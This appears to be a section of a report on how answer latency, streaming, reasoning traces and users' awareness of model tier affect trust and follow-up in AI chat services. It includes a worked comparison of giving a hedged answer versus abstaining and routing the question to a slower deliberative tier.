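People may respond more to watching an answer appear than to the length of the wait. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer almost at once instead of streaming a new one as the model wrote it. For 265 answers that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. Voters also called the replayed version incorrect more often.

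Among streamed answers, slower ones had no detectable advantage in votes. Fast tiers normally stream their answers, so they should mostly avoid this penalty. But a company that compares votes on answers to judge a tier's hedging has to deliver all those answers the same way.

Longer waits also made people less likely to continue a conversation. Across 324,029 conversations on the site, doubling the waiting time lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), slower replies also made virtual agents seem less competent. Someone who waits two minutes for a deliberative tier may get a better first answer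 but never ask a follow-up question, such as one about dose.

A deliberative tier can also show some of its reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people with a high-school education to judge AI answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were right, and each version had 25 participants.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
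|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted right answers more often when they saw a reasoning trace, but accepted wrong answers equally often with and without one. The data therefore only partly support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Giving arguments on both sides looks promising, but it reduced accepted errors by only 7 points, which could also easily be chance.

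Hesitation in a reasoning trace doesn't reliably make people wary either. In the small study reported in *ReTrace* (2025), some participants felt more doubt after seeing a model repeatedly check itself, but most of the others said that understanding the reasoning made them more confident.

### Knowing which tier answered

No experiment seems to have tested whether people know which model or mode answered them, but there are some signs that many wouldn't. In the study by Tan and colleagues, nearly one in five people who waited 20 seconds reported noticing no delay. After OpenAI changed ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, users could see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button, according to The Decoder, but they had to know to look there.

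Users may not be able to find out which model they are using by asking it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers typically named Google as the company that trained it but didn't name the model. That model is now old, and a company can put the correct name in a model's instructions.

A model can be identified from its answers, but not in a way that ordinary users would try. The method in *Forty Questions* (2026) compares one-word answers to forty everyday questions and picks the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. When the researchers applied it to 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the others matched the advertised model with its reasoning switched off. A developer who pays for a deliberative mode could therefore get a fast one and need a statistical test to detect the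 difference.

Users who don't know which tier is answering can't adjust for its reliability. This strengthens the earlier argument that every tier should need the same level of confidence before it answers without a hedge. It matters less for deciding when a tier should escalate a doubtful question, because a company can do this without the user knowing which tier received the question first.

### Switching to a slower tier

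Researchers also don't seem to have tested whether people switch to a slower mode, rephrase the question or go elsewhere when told that the slower mode would do better. Usage figures provide only a hint, because the people who chose longer thinking hadn't been warned about a particular answer. Kagan and colleagues' finding that people avoid two-stage customer service suggests some reluctance to switch. But clicking a button beside an answer takes less effort than waiting for a human agent, so more people might do it.

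The missing figure matters for the choice between a hedge and an abstention with a button for the deliberative tier. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many people would have to press it. Their participants went along with 89% of the right answers that had a first-person hedge and 48% of the wrong ones. Suppose people use a fast tier's answers at the same rates, and those who reject an answer do nothing, which is worth 0. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the value of giving it with a hedge is

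0.70 × 0.89 − 0.30 × 0.48 × λ

The table compares this with the deliberative tier from the earlier example, which gets 80% of questions right and 5% wrong, with a penalty of 0.10 for the wait.

| Penalty for an error, λ | Value of the hedged answer | Value if the person switches | Share who must switch for abstaining to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 35% |
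| 9 | −0.67 | 0.25 | Any share |

Abstaining on a quiz question is worthwhile only if most users press the button, so the fast tier should normally give the hedged answer. When users are about to take two medicines together, abstaining is better even if none of them press the button, as long as they don't take the pills anyway. If users who ignore the button tend to guess or ask a less careful chatbot, abstaining is worth less than the table suggests.

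The second position is stronger when the company passes the question on automatically, because nobody has to be persuaded to press a button. Some people may still leave during the wait.
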